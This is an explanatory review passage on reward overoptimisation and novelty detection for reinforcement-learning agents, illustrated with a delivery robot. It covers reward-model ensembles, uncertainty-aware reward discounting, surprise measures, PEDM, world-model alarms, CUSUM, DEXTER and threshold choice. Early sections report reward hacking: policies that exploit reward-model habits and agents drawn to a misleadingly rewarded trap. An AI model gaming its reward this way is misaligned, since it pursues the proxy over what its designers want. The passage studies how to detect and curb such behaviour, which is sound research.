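- About 8% of answers in the preference data took the form of a list, whether people had preferred them or not. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about 50% did.
- Summaries became twice as long and copied twice as much from the source text. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, and training exaggerated this.
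- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

In each case all or most members favoured the habit, so the ensemble did too. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the data. Reinforcement learning then moves answers into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way, as the five slopes do. Eisenstein and colleagues expect dropout to have the same weakness, since it doesn't account for distance from the data either.

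Later work mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three linear heads resisted overoptimisation about as well as three separate models. Heads on a shared network can differ very little, so the two probably performed alike mainly because the separate models were also similar to each other. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model made of several specialised parts, cites a comparison in which ensembles whose members each had their own small adjustments inside the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with separate linear heads.

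### Uncertainty-aware reward discounting

The most recent proposal adds disagreement between people to disagreement between models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trains five Q-functions and also collects three estimates of each reward from simulated annotators. The agent usually chooses the action with the highest score

score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

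where μ is the average of the Q-functions, σ_m is their spread and σ_h is the spread of the annotators' estimates. In the experiments, λ is 2 and both weights α and β are 0.5.

The main test is a 6-by-6 grid. Reaching the goal adds 10 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.1, and a trap adds 4 although the true objective penalises it. Singha switched off parts of the method to find out which ones matter.

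| Agent | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Five Q-functions, no discount | 14.8 |
| Five Q-functions and annotators, no discount | 13.5 |
| Discount based on annotators only | 9 |
| Discount based on Q-functions only | 4 |
| Discount based on both | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty without acting on it hardly helped. Singha also compared the full method with DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, and three more cautious algorithms in a 10-by-10 grid with three traps. Those four each visited traps between 4,290 and 4,367 times, while the new method visited them 274 times, 93.6% fewer than DQN. The four algorithms optimised the same misleading reward but had no access to the annotators' disagreement.

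One of the simulated annotators adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so high disagreement between annotators (σ_h) marks the traps by design. Real annotators may all overlook the same problem, and then σ_h would be low. The spread of the Q-functions becomes a weaker warning over time. Singha reports that it shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with the trap, which is expected because every Q-function learns from the same observed reward of 4.

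The formula also raises the scores of uncertain actions when their values are negative. Suppose one action has a value of −10 with no uncertainty, and another has an average value of −12 with both spreads at 1. The second action's score is −12/3 = −4, so it ranks above the first despite being worse and less certain. Singha's proofs that uncertainty lowers the score assume positive values. The convergence proof treats the discount as a fixed factor on each reward, but the agent computes it from Q-functions that change throughout training.

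Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. For the 10-by-10 grid, one table gives 10 trap visits for the new method in the final 100 episodes and another gives 274. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return in the small grid, but the returns in the same table are 9.1 and −4.0, a gap of 13.1 by the paper's own definition. An agent that used all 40 steps without reaching the goal would get a return of exactly −4.0, while one that went almost straight to the goal would get 9.1. The agent may therefore have avoided the trap partly because it avoided the goal as well.

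## Surprise, prediction error and chance events

An ensemble method compares the predictions of several models with each other, while a surprise method compares a model's prediction with what happens. The next sensor reading shows whether the prediction was right, so nobody has to label the data. But some events stay unpredictable however familiar they are. The delivery robot may drive past the same pigeons every morning and still be unable to predict where each one will fly, so a detector that reacts to everything unpredictable would keep raising false alarms.

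How a detector treats the pigeons depends on how its designers define surprise. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18 mathematical definitions, most of them from research on the brain. Three are enough to understand the detectors in this section.

### Three measures of one coin flip

Prediction error is the distance between the predicted and the actual outcome, usually squared. Surprisal depends on the probability p that the model gave to the outcome beforehand:

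surprisal = −log p(outcome)

Bayesian surprise measures how much the outcome changes a belief. With p(M) for the probability of a hypothesis M before the observation D, and p(M | D) for its probability afterwards, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Bayesian surprise = Σ p(M | D) × log( p(M | D) / p(M) )

summed over all hypotheses. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits. One bit is 0.69 nats.

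Suppose two people watch a coin flip. The novice considers every probability of heads equally likely. The expert's belief is a Beta(100, 100) distribution, which is what the novice would believe after seeing 99 heads and 99 tails. Both expect heads with probability one half, so the flip carries 1 bit of surprisal for each of them. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, both also have a squared error of 0.25.

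After a coin lands heads once, the novice's probability density for the chance of heads θ changes from 1 everywhere to 2θ. The Bayesian surprise is the integral of 2θ ln(2θ) from 0 to 1, which is ln 2 − ½, or about 0.19 nats. The same flip hardly changes the expert's belief.

| | Squared error | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.25 | 1 bit (0.69 nats) | 0.19 nats |
| Expert | 0.25 | 1 bit (0.69 nats) | 0.0025 nats |

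Prediction error and surprisal do not distinguish the novice, who learns something from the coin flip, from the expert, who learns almost nothing. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits surprisal into Bayesian surprise, which measures learning, and the uncertainty that remains after the observation. The novice's surprisal of 0.69 nats consists of 0.19 nats of Bayesian surprise and 0.50 nats of remaining uncertainty. Nearly all of the expert's surprisal is remaining uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of the coin.

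Some papers, such as *VASE* (Xu, McCane and Szymanski, 2019), reverse the order of the two beliefs in the divergence. With the reversed order, the novice's flip has a Bayesian surprise of 0.31 nats, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

*Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that Bayesian surprise becomes "stubborn" as data accumulate, so it can miss rare events that matter. Suppose an expert who has seen many flips of a coin then sees ten heads in a row, an event to which the expert assigns a probability of about 1 in 800. The Bayesian surprise of the whole run is 0.23 nats, barely more than a novice gets from a single flip. One correction, confidence-corrected surprise, compares the current belief with the one a novice would hold after the same observation. It reacts however much data came before, but it also gives the expert about 1.9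 nats for an ordinary flip.

The other weakness of Bayesian surprise is that it can miss events that are improbable under every hypothesis considered. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, describe an observation that is very improbable under both of an observer's hypotheses. It is a strong outlier, but it doesn't help to decide between them, so the Bayesian surprise is small. Suppose the delivery robot considers only that the pavement is dry or that it is wet, and somebody picks the robot up. If this has a probability of 0.001 under both hypotheses, the surprisal is about 10 bits but the Bayesian surprise is zero. A novelty detector should react to that event.

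### The noisy television

The expert's coin is a small version of the noisy television problem, which is well known in exploration. To make agents explore, designers often add a reward bonus for states with a high prediction error. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent in front of a television that shows white noise. The agent can never predict the next image, so it keeps getting the bonus and keeps watching, although there is nothing to learn.

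If each of a screen's 100 pixels is black or white at random, every image carries 100 bits of surprisal, and the prediction error is as high for the millionth image as for the first. Bayesian surprise falls towards zero once the observer has worked out that the screen shows noise. Itti and Baldi note that a shower of randomly coloured pixels soon stops being surprising by this measure. In their experiment, 72% of people's gaze shifts went to places in a video with above-average Bayesian surprise, which predicted gaze better than a measure based on outliers did. This supports Bayesian surprise as a description of human attention, but is little evidence of its value as an alarm for unfamiliar states.

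A noisy television, which can distract a curious agent, causes false alarms in a novelty detector. The delivery robot might pass a fountain, a tree in the wind or a shop window with a flickering sign. If the threshold is low enough to detect small changes elsewhere, the detector raises an alarm every time the robot passes one of these. Raising the threshold stops these alarms, but the detector then misses small changes in quiet places.

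### Subtracting chance

If the model estimates how random each outcome is, the detector can take that into account. A model can predict a bell curve for each feature, with an average μ and a standard deviation σ, instead of a single value. Apart from terms that don't depend on the outcome, the surprisal is then

(outcome − μ)² / (2σ²)

Suppose the model predicts the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres in a corridor and 0.5 metres among pigeons. If the score is half the squared error divided by the variance, an error of half a metre scores 50 in the corridor and 0.5 among the pigeons, so the pigeons don't trigger an alarm. But if a child runs out from among them and also changes the distance by half a metre, that error scores 0.5 too. Dividing by the variance hides real changes wherever there is a lot of ordinary randomness.

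This formula is a case of what Wang and colleagues call residual information surprise, which is the surprisal of the observed outcome minus that of the most probable one. For the random screen it is always zero, since all images are equally likely. Wang and colleagues object that finding the most probable outcome requires an omniscient oracle. A robot can estimate that outcome with its own model, but the model also learned σ from data and may get it badly wrong in an unfamiliar state. If σ is too large, the detector misses the state, and if it is too small, ordinary randomness triggers false alarms.

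In an ensemble of models that each predict a mean and a standard deviation σ, σ estimates the randomness of the outcome. A wide spread between the predicted means suggests missing data, but models that share an error can agree even where data is missing.

Le and colleagues instead ask whether the surprise itself is new. They represent it as a list of differences between predicted and observed values, and try to reconstruct that list from earlier ones. A memory stores the lists from the current episode, and an autoencoder learns those that recur across episodes. A kind of prediction error that has occurred many times is easy to reconstruct, so the agent gets a small bonus for it even if the error is large.

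One experiment used a 3D maze where the agent had to find a red box and could turn on a television showing white noise at any time. An agent without any exploration bonus reached a score of 0.85. Random network distillation with a surprise memory reached 0.9, and was the only exploration bonus that did better than no bonus. Random network distillation without the memory did worse. Its fixed target network makes it immune to randomness in what it predicts, but here the input was random, so each image of static was a new state for the trained network.

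Surprise novelty has a weakness as an alarm because of how it handles noise. The autoencoder can learn to copy random input straight to its output, so the television's random images no longer count as novel. If it copies everything that well, a new kind of prediction failure also has a reconstruction error near zero, and the alarm would miss it.

### The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, combine probabilistic predictions with an ensemble. Their detector, PEDM, works in four steps:

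1. Run the trained policy in its familiar environment and record the transitions.
2. Train five neural networks on them, each from different starting weights and on its own random sample of the data. Each network predicts a bell curve for every feature of the next state, given the current state and action.
3. At each step in use, draw 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all.
4. After the action, compute the squared difference between each of these and the real next state, averaged over the features. The novelty score is the smallest of the 1,000 differences.

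Because the score is the smallest squared error among the sampled predictions, one good prediction is enough for a transition to count as familiar. Suppose the delivery robot is travelling at 2 m/s, which moves it 0.20 metres per step, and the networks predict this distance with a standard deviation of 0.01 metres. If the robot moves 0.21 metres, some sample will almost match, and the score is close to zero. If its wheels spin on ice and it moves only 0.05 metres, the closest sample is around 0.17 metres, and the score is about 0.014. But if the networks had learned a standard deviation of 0.1 metres from rough ground at the depot, some samples would be close to 0.05 metres, and the slip on ice would score almost zero.

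The smallest difference between the sampled and real next states worked better than the average, median or largest. Haider and colleagues note that with enough samples the smallest difference would approach zero for any next state, but they did not see this with 200 samples per network. Sampling also worked better than computing the probability density of the real next state, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.84 for HalfCheetah, the simulated runner. They attribute this advantage to the mismatch between density and probability that also affects density models with many features.

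The tests of PEDM used four simulated robots with changes such as a different body weight or motor strength. On a pole-balancing task, detectors based on density or distance did badly even when the changes were severe, and several scored below chance. The robot moves into position at the start of each run, and this phase is so short that few of the recorded states come from it. The density detectors therefore gave it higher anomaly scores than the faults. PEDM scored 0.96 because moving into position follows the same physics as the rest of the run, which makes it easy to predict.

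### Comparing what a world model expects with what arrives

A world model is similar to a dynamics model but larger, and it learns to predict what the agent will observe, often from camera images. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model called DreamerV2 to detect novelty. DreamerV2 compresses each image into a short code and keeps a running summary of past images and actions. It is trained to predict the code from the summary alone.

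The method calculates four probability distributions over the code for the current image:

- the full distribution, from the summary and the image;
- the history distribution, from the summary without the image;
- the image distribution, from the image with an empty summary;
- the blank distribution, from neither.

The novelty score is the divergence of the full distribution from the history distribution. It is a form of Bayesian surprise because it measures how much the image changes the model's prediction. But it concerns the world's current hidden state, whereas the coin example concerned a fixed property of the coin.

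Most detectors would now compare the score with a threshold that somebody chose. Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that choosing one requires some idea of how large the unknown changes will be. They compute a limit at every step instead, and raise an alarm unless

KL(full ‖ history) ≤ KL(full ‖ blank) − KL(full ‖ image)

The limit on the right-hand side is large when the image alone brings the model close to its full distribution. Suppose that on a familiar step the score is 1, the blank distribution is 20 away from the full one and the image distribution is 5 away. The limit is 20 − 5 = 15, so there is no alarm. If something strange then appears, the summary no longer predicts the image, and the score rises to 12. The model also interprets the image alone less well, so the image distribution is now 14 away, the limit drops to 6 and the alarm goes off. If the image distribution is further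 away than the blank one, the limit is negative, and the alarm is certain because the score is a divergence and cannot be negative.

The inequality is a useful approximation, but Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that it can fail without any novelty because the Kullback–Leibler divergence isn't a true distance. They also derive the inequality for a perfectly trained model. If the alarm fires too often, the firm has no setting to adjust. A noisy television would probably be a borderline case. The history would not help to predict the image, so the history distribution would be about as far away as the blank one and the two sides of the inequality would be nearly equal.

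The researchers trained agents in a grid world with a locked door, four Atari games and four simulated robots seen through a camera. Then they changed something and measured the delay, the number of steps between the first visible sign of the change and the alarm. One baseline, RIQN, is an ensemble that predicts each feature and adds up its errors over time. The other compares the pixels of two images that the world model generates, one before and one after it receives the actual image. The researchers tuned the settings of both baselines for each group of tasks. The table gives the delay in steps, followed by the AUROC.

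| Change | World-model limit | Pixel comparison | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the cars turn invisible | 0.01 or less; at least 0.99 | 2.3; at least 0.99 | 2.9; 0.94 |
| Kangaroo: the player jumps to another floor | 9.9; 0.79 | 85.2; 0.28 | 166.3; 0.54 |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 52.6; 0.71 | 22.5; 0.61 | 347.5; 0.51 |
| Grid world: lava appears near the goal | 0.11; 0.73 | 0.17; 0.77 | 0.01 or less; 0.76 |
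| Pole balancing: the pole is heavier | 51.9; 0.80 | 45.4; 0.53 | 6.2; 0.92 |
| Four-legged runner: much stiffer joints | 112.9; 0.51 | 52.9; 0.42 | 103.0; 0.49 |

The world-model limit was best at detecting changes that are visible at once, and none of the methods detected the stiffer joints. The world-model limit's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment, whereas RIQN's averaged 28% on the robots and 31% on the Atari games, and reached 68% on pole balancing. RIQN's short delays on some robot tasks may therefore be partly luck, since an alarm that fires often is likely to fire soon after a change. The AUROC measures only the score on the left-hand side of the inequality, so it doesn't show whether the limit on the right is well placed.

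The limit also depends on the type of world model. In Freeway, a transformer-based version took 2.8 to 13.4 steps to react, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.88. Diffusion models that predict images directly have no code to compare, so the researchers compared pixels instead.

In another grid-world test, similar to the case of a wrong reward, the goal was still there but no longer worked, and the method should have flagged only transitions that touched it. Its accuracy was 0.49. A world model that learns alongside a policy trains only on the states that policy visits. The agent had always walked from left to right in training, so the world model had no views of the back of the door, and the method raised false alarms there. After the researchers trained the agent from both sides, accuracy rose to 0.91.

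### Before or after the action

PEDM and the world-model method can score an action only after the robot has taken it. Bayesian surprise about the model is available even later, because the agent must update its belief before the change can be measured. Xu and colleagues avoid waiting for that update by averaging the surprisal over all the models in the agent's belief, but they still need the action's outcome.

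How much the delay matters depends on the harm. At ten steps a second, the delivery robot detects the ice after sliding for a tenth of a second, and it can still brake for the rest of the street. The alarm comes too late to prevent damage if the unfamiliar event is a collision or a single irreversible action, such as driving off a kerb.

Scoring the spread of the predictions can give an earlier alarm, because the spread is available before the robot moves. Haider and colleagues tried this with the same five networks.

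| AUROC | Pole balancing | HalfCheetah | Pusher arm | Reacher arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions, before acting | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Prediction error, after acting | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

On two of the four robots, the early score was no better than chance. One suspected reason is that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes about disturbed states. A simpler reason, which no ensemble can overcome, is that when a motor weakens between steps, the state and proposed action may look exactly as they did before, and only the outcome differs.

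The other way is to score imagined successors, the states that the dynamics model predicts for proposed actions. This catches the robot's proposal to speed up beside a pedestrian, as long as the score depends on speed and distance together.

Checking whether the predicted state is familiar gives false reassurance on ice. A model that has never had data from ice predicts that braking will stop the robot a metre before the crossing, which is a familiar state, but the robot slides into the road. Looking further ahead makes this worse. Haider and colleagues note that learned dynamics models predict well over short horizons but much less well over longer ones, which is why they frame detection as a one-step problem. If each step multiplies the error by 1.1, a 1-centimetre error grows to 7 centimetres after 20 steps and to more than a metre after 50. An agent that plans with the model may also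 choose plans because of such errors.

It makes sense to use both checks. The prediction error from the last step shows whether the model is reliable now. If the error is high, the robot should slow down and stop trusting the next states the model predicts. The error doesn't help on the first icy step, because it was measured on dry ground.

### Predictable states outside the reward's reach

Even a perfectly timed surprise score measures only whether the world behaves as the model predicted. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes two ways an agent can leave its training conditions. The agent can reach a state it rarely or never encountered in training, or enter an environment where actions have different consequences. The paper argues that methods that detect changed transitions, such as PEDM, can't identify unfamiliar states.

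A dynamics model may raise an alarm in an unfamiliar state, but only if its predictions happen to be wrong there. When the delivery robot races past a pedestrian, it moves 0.20 metres per step, as it did in the empty yard. A dynamics model that has learned how the robot drives predicts this correctly, so the prediction error is ordinary, and surprisal and Bayesian surprise are low. The sleeping dog doesn't move, so a model that predicts positions predicts the dog's position correctly until the robot hits it.

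Improving the dynamics model makes this blind spot larger. If the firm replaced the learned model with an excellent physics simulator that also covers steep streets, the robot's 4 m/s would be as predictable as its progress through the yard. The simulator would raise fewer false alarms and predict braking distances better, but the designed reward would still be twice as high at 4 m/s as at 2 m/s.

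## False alarms and where to set the threshold

A detector needs a threshold before its score can stop a robot, and one that looks strict can still produce too many alarms. Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors and set nearly every threshold so that about 5% of undisturbed steps would exceed it. On fresh undisturbed runs, most of the detectors then raised an alarm on about 4.9% of steps, or about 24 times in a 500-step episode. The delivery robot takes ten steps a second, so at that rate it would get a false alarm about every two seconds.

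### How many alarms are genuine

Suppose one step in 10,000 in town is unfamiliar, and the firm's detector catches 95% of unfamiliar steps and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Over 10,000 steps it raises an average of about 500 false alarms and 0.95 genuine ones, so about one alarm in 527 is genuine.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1 in 527 |
| 5% | 100% | 1 in 501 |
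| 0.5% | 95% | 1 in 54 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1 in 2 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 1 in 3 |

When unfamiliar steps are rare, cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth raises the share of alarms that are genuine almost tenfold, while catching every unfamiliar step hardly raises it. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer systems for intruders, and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits how well such software performs. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the event is.

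Unfamiliar steps usually come in runs, which helps a little because the detector only has to fire once per run. But if each run lasts 100 steps, there is only one run per million steps, or about 28 hours of driving, and the detector raises 50,000 false alarms in that time. Even if these come in bursts of 20, the firm has to deal with 2,500 bursts for each run of unfamiliar steps.

The damage from false alarms depends on how the firm responds. If every alarm stops the robot for ten seconds, 24 alarms add four minutes to a 50-second trip. If the alarms go to an operator instead, the operator will soon stop reading them. If the operator checks one alarm in ten at random, a detection rate of 95% falls to 9.5%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes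 waiting-time policies as a compromise. The delivery robot could similarly slow down at the first alarm and stop only if more follow.

### Run length

The same per-step false alarm rate can produce false alarms in very different fractions of episodes. At a 5% rate and 500 steps per episode, almost every episode contains a false alarm if the steps are independent, but only 5% do if the false alarms fill whole episodes. Real detectors fall between these extremes because successive states are similar, so false alarms cluster.

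Engineers who monitor factories and power plants often use the average run length instead, which is the average number of steps until the first false alarm when nothing has changed. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a review, calls it the mean time to false alarm and calls its reciprocal the false alarm rate. If the steps are independent and the false alarm rate is 5% per step, the average run length is 20 steps, or two seconds for the delivery robot. One false alarm per eight-hour shift would require an average run length of 288,000 steps.

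Detectors with the same average run length can differ in how often they raise early false alarms. For example, two detectors might each have an average run length of about 10,000 steps. The first has a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of firing at each step, so it fires within the first 500 steps in 4.9% of runs. The second fires at the first step in half of all runs and after 20,000 steps in the rest. A robot using the second detector on 500-step trips would get a false alarm on half of them.

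The problem is smaller for several standard detection schemes. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that their run length is approximately exponential when the average is long. The average is then enough to estimate the chance of a false alarm within t steps, which is about 1 − exp(−t / average run length).

Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, studies a type of score that rules out early false alarms without this approximation. An e-detector is a nonnegative score that starts at zero. On familiar data, its expected value when the run stops is at most the expected number of steps taken, whatever rule decides when to stop. An alarm when the score reaches b then guarantees an average run length of at least b, and also

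P(false alarm by step t) ≤ t / b

If each run stops at the alarm or at step t, whichever comes first, the final score is at least b in every run with an alarm, and its expected value is at most t. So b times the chance of an alarm can't exceed t. With b = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in a 500-step episode is at most 5%. The firm still needs a score whose expected value stays within this limit, which requires assumptions about what familiar data look like.

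### Rules for choosing a threshold

The percentile rule sets the threshold at a percentile, such as the 95th, of the scores on undisturbed runs. It needs no examples of unfamiliar states, and in the comparison by Mittag and colleagues it produced almost exactly the false-alarm rate they chose. But that rate is per step, and it holds only for data like the undisturbed runs used for calibration.

The maximum rule sets the threshold at the highest score in the undisturbed data. This makes false alarms rare, but a single odd step can set the threshold too high, just as it can make the limits of a range check too wide. Collecting more undisturbed data can raise the threshold but never lower it.

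A firm that wants to limit the share of episodes with a false alarm can take the highest score from each undisturbed episode and set the threshold at a percentile of those scores. It uses the highest score because an episode counts as a false alarm if the score crosses the threshold even once. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this with successful runs of robots that act on images and instructions. A target of 1% of episodes requires roughly 100 undisturbed episodes, whereas a per-step percentile needs only a few because it can use every step.

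None of these rules accounts for the cost of a mistake. The detector in the opening example had a false-alarm rate of 2% and a detection rate of 80% with its high threshold, and 15% and 95% with its low one. If one step in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a false alarm costs F, and a miss costs M, the expected costs per 10,000 steps are as follows.

| Choice | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | M | M is below 250 F |
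| High threshold | 200 F + 0.2 M | M is between 250 F and about 8,700 F |
| Low threshold | 1,500 F + 0.05 M | M is above about 8,700 F |

If a false alarm costs the firm one euro of lost time, the detector is worth switching on only if a missed unfamiliar step costs more than 250 euros on average. The low threshold would make sense for hazards like driving into a person. To use this rule, the firm has to estimate how often unfamiliar steps occur and how many the detector catches, and it has the least data on those two numbers.

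### Adding up evidence over time

A small deviation that lasts can be convincing, even though a single step gives little evidence. The simplest way to detect one is to average the last L scores. Suppose the scores are independent and bell-shaped, and that an unfamiliar situation raises them by one standard deviation. A threshold on single scores with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 26% of the unfamiliar steps. Averaging 20 scores makes the random variation about 4.5 times smaller, so a new threshold with the same false-alarm rate catches 99.8% once all 20 scores come from the unfamiliar situation. In practice the gain is smaller because successive scores are correlated.

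The window also delays the alarm. Mittag and colleagues measured this for ACTI, their detector, which compares how likely a transition is forwards and backwards. At a medium fault strength, increasing the window from 1 to 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and the average delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Their faults last until the end of the episode, but the delivery robot's fast pass would fill only half of a 20-step window, so the average score would rise half as much as if the pass filled it.

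The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, has no fixed window. It keeps a running total

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − v − k)

where e_t is the score at step t, v is its average on familiar data, and k is a slack that pulls the total back towards zero. An alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose v = 1, k = 0.5 and the threshold is 5. If the score rises to 2 and stays there, the total grows by 0.5 per step and the alarm goes off after ten steps. A single score of 6 adds only 4.5, so it raises no alarm, and the total returns to zero within nine ordinary steps. A detector that compared each score with 5 would raise an alarm on the single 6 but never on the lasting 2.

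According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden showed that CUSUM is close to optimal when false alarms are very rare. By his criterion, the best method is the one with the shortest worst-case detection delay among those whose average run length exceeds a chosen value. However, Ramdas points out that much of this theory assumes the engineer knows the distribution of the data before and after the change. The firm has data on the depot but not on what the robot will encounter in town.

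### DEXTER

DEXTER, the 2024 detector by Nasvytis and colleagues, brought both ideas into novelty detection for reinforcement learning. They objected that earlier tests used disturbances that were either constant or independent from step to step. But a smudge on a camera lens causes a series of related errors, each of which may be too small to notice.

They therefore built tests in which the amount of noise stays constant, but at a random moment the noise changes from independent to correlated with its own value one or two steps earlier. PEDM, the ensemble that scores the error of its sampled predictions, did little better than chance in most of these tests. DEXTER, whose statistics here cover a window of ten steps and include how strongly a feature's values are correlated over time, beat PEDM in 30 of the 32 settings.

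DEXTER+C adds up DEXTER's scores with a CUSUM. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers run the sum on undisturbed episodes, record its maximum in each, and choose the value that only 1% of those maximums exceed. The table gives the average number of steps before an alarm on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. PEDM+C is PEDM with the same accumulation. An episode without an alarm counts as about 200 steps.

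| Change | DEXTER+C | PEDM+C |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise becomes correlated | 13–23 | 79–199 |
| Minor faults in the motors or physics | 42–48 | 76–200 |
| Severe faults in the motors or physics | 50–200 | 1–3 |

PEDM reacts to a severe fault almost at once because a single step is enough to contradict its prediction, so Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two.

Two details of DEXTER+C could cause more false alarms than the 1% target. First, the published algorithm resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative during use, but not while the researchers are choosing the threshold, so the sum can climb higher during use than it did when they set the threshold. Second, the algorithm subtracts only the average familiar score at each step, with no extra amount (slack) to pull the sum back down. On familiar data, the sum therefore drifts at random, and its typical height grows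 with the square root of the number of steps. A threshold chosen on 200-step episodes would almost certainly cause a false alarm at some point in a robot's eight-hour shift.

### OOD-RL-Bench

OOD-RL-Bench, the first of the two benchmarks by Mittag and colleagues, uses one trained policy in a lunar lander simulation. Each of the nine faults begins at step 166 of a 500-step run and lasts until the end. Five faults change only the recorded observations, for example by adding noise or replacing each reading with an older one. The other four act during the flight, because faults such as a stuck engine control change where the lander goes next. Each fault has 20 runs, and the table gives averages over the nine faults.

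| Detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 37.8% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74.2% | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 80.6% | 146 |

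Mittag and colleagues attribute PEDM's long delay to its threshold, which was the highest score on undisturbed data. Disturbed scores were usually higher than undisturbed scores from the same point in the episode, but they stayed below that maximum for most of the episode. When a fault changed the lander's movement by a constant factor, PEDM had a higher AUROC than time-series features (0.927 versus 0.899) but a much longer delay (297 steps versus 27). PEDM raised no alarms in the 20 runs with a fault that altered the physics only while the main engine fired.

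This fault was also the hardest to detect, with a best AUROC of 0.636, followed by delayed observations at 0.697. The best detectors for noise, missing readings and shifted readings each reached at least 0.997. As the change in the lander's movement grew from the weakest to the strongest setting, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.927 and its false-alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 70% to 17%.

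The CUSUM in this benchmark adds up deviations of the lander's state rather than of a novelty score. A lander descends during every run, so its height is far from average at the start and at the end even when nothing is wrong. This probably explains why the method did no better than chance.

### Scores that rise during a normal run

Researchers often measure detection within one run by checking whether scores are higher after a fault than before it. But many scores rise towards the end of a run even without a fault, for example when a lander touches the ground and its movement becomes harder to predict. A detector that used the step number as its score would have an AUROC of 1 in such a test, since every step after the fault has a higher number than every step before it.

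Mittag and colleagues checked for this effect by treating the last two thirds of undisturbed runs as if they contained a fault. Lyapunov divergence separated them from the first third with an AUROC of 0.812, although there was nothing to detect. PEDM and four other detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68. The follow-up repeated the check in six simulations, and eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, appeared to detect something.

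Matched-time comparison removes the effect by pairing each disturbed run with an undisturbed run that starts from the same random seed. It compares the two runs' scores at the same step, for every step after the fault begins. The step number, if used as a detection score, would then have an AUROC of 0.5 because it is the same in both runs. In the first benchmark, the average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539 for Lyapunov divergence and from 0.935 to 0.874 for PEDM.

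The choice of test can change a conclusion. A small pilot study for the follow-up suggested that giving a detector the agent's actions raised its AUROC by 0.09. The pilot used one policy and compared scores within runs. With ten policies and matched times, the gain was 0.01. The DEXTER tests also labelled the steps before a change as familiar and the steps after it as unfamiliar, so drift could have affected their AUROC values, but DEXTER passed the follow-up's check on undisturbed runs.

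A delivery robot in use has no identical undisturbed run to compare with, but its detector can subtract the usual score for each step number, learned from earlier runs. For ACTI, at medium fault strength, subtracting a separate usual score for each step rather than one for all steps raised the AUROC by 0.009 and shortened the delay by 16 steps. This works if step 300 is a similar moment in every run, as it roughly is for a lander. The delivery robot's trips differ in length, so step 300 could be in a corridor or on a crossing. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a constant threshold instead, because unfamiliar conditions can change how fast a robot works, so that step numbers no longer match between runs.

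### Six simulations and fifteen detectors

The follow-up adds a swinging double pendulum, three simulated walking or running robots, and a simplified Breakout game to the lunar lander. In each simulation, the researchers trained ten policies and fitted every detector separately for each policy. They set the fault strengths from each fault's effect on the data before running any detector, to avoid choosing strengths that suited a particular one.

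Of the 54 combinations of fault and simulation, 15 failed this screening, for instance because a stronger setting had a smaller effect. Only four faults passed in all six simulations: noise, missing readings, shifted readings and a stuck control. The main results cover only these four, so they leave out the two faults that were hardest to detect in the first benchmark.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay in steps |
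|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| ACTI+O | 0.957 | 13.0% | 15.9 |
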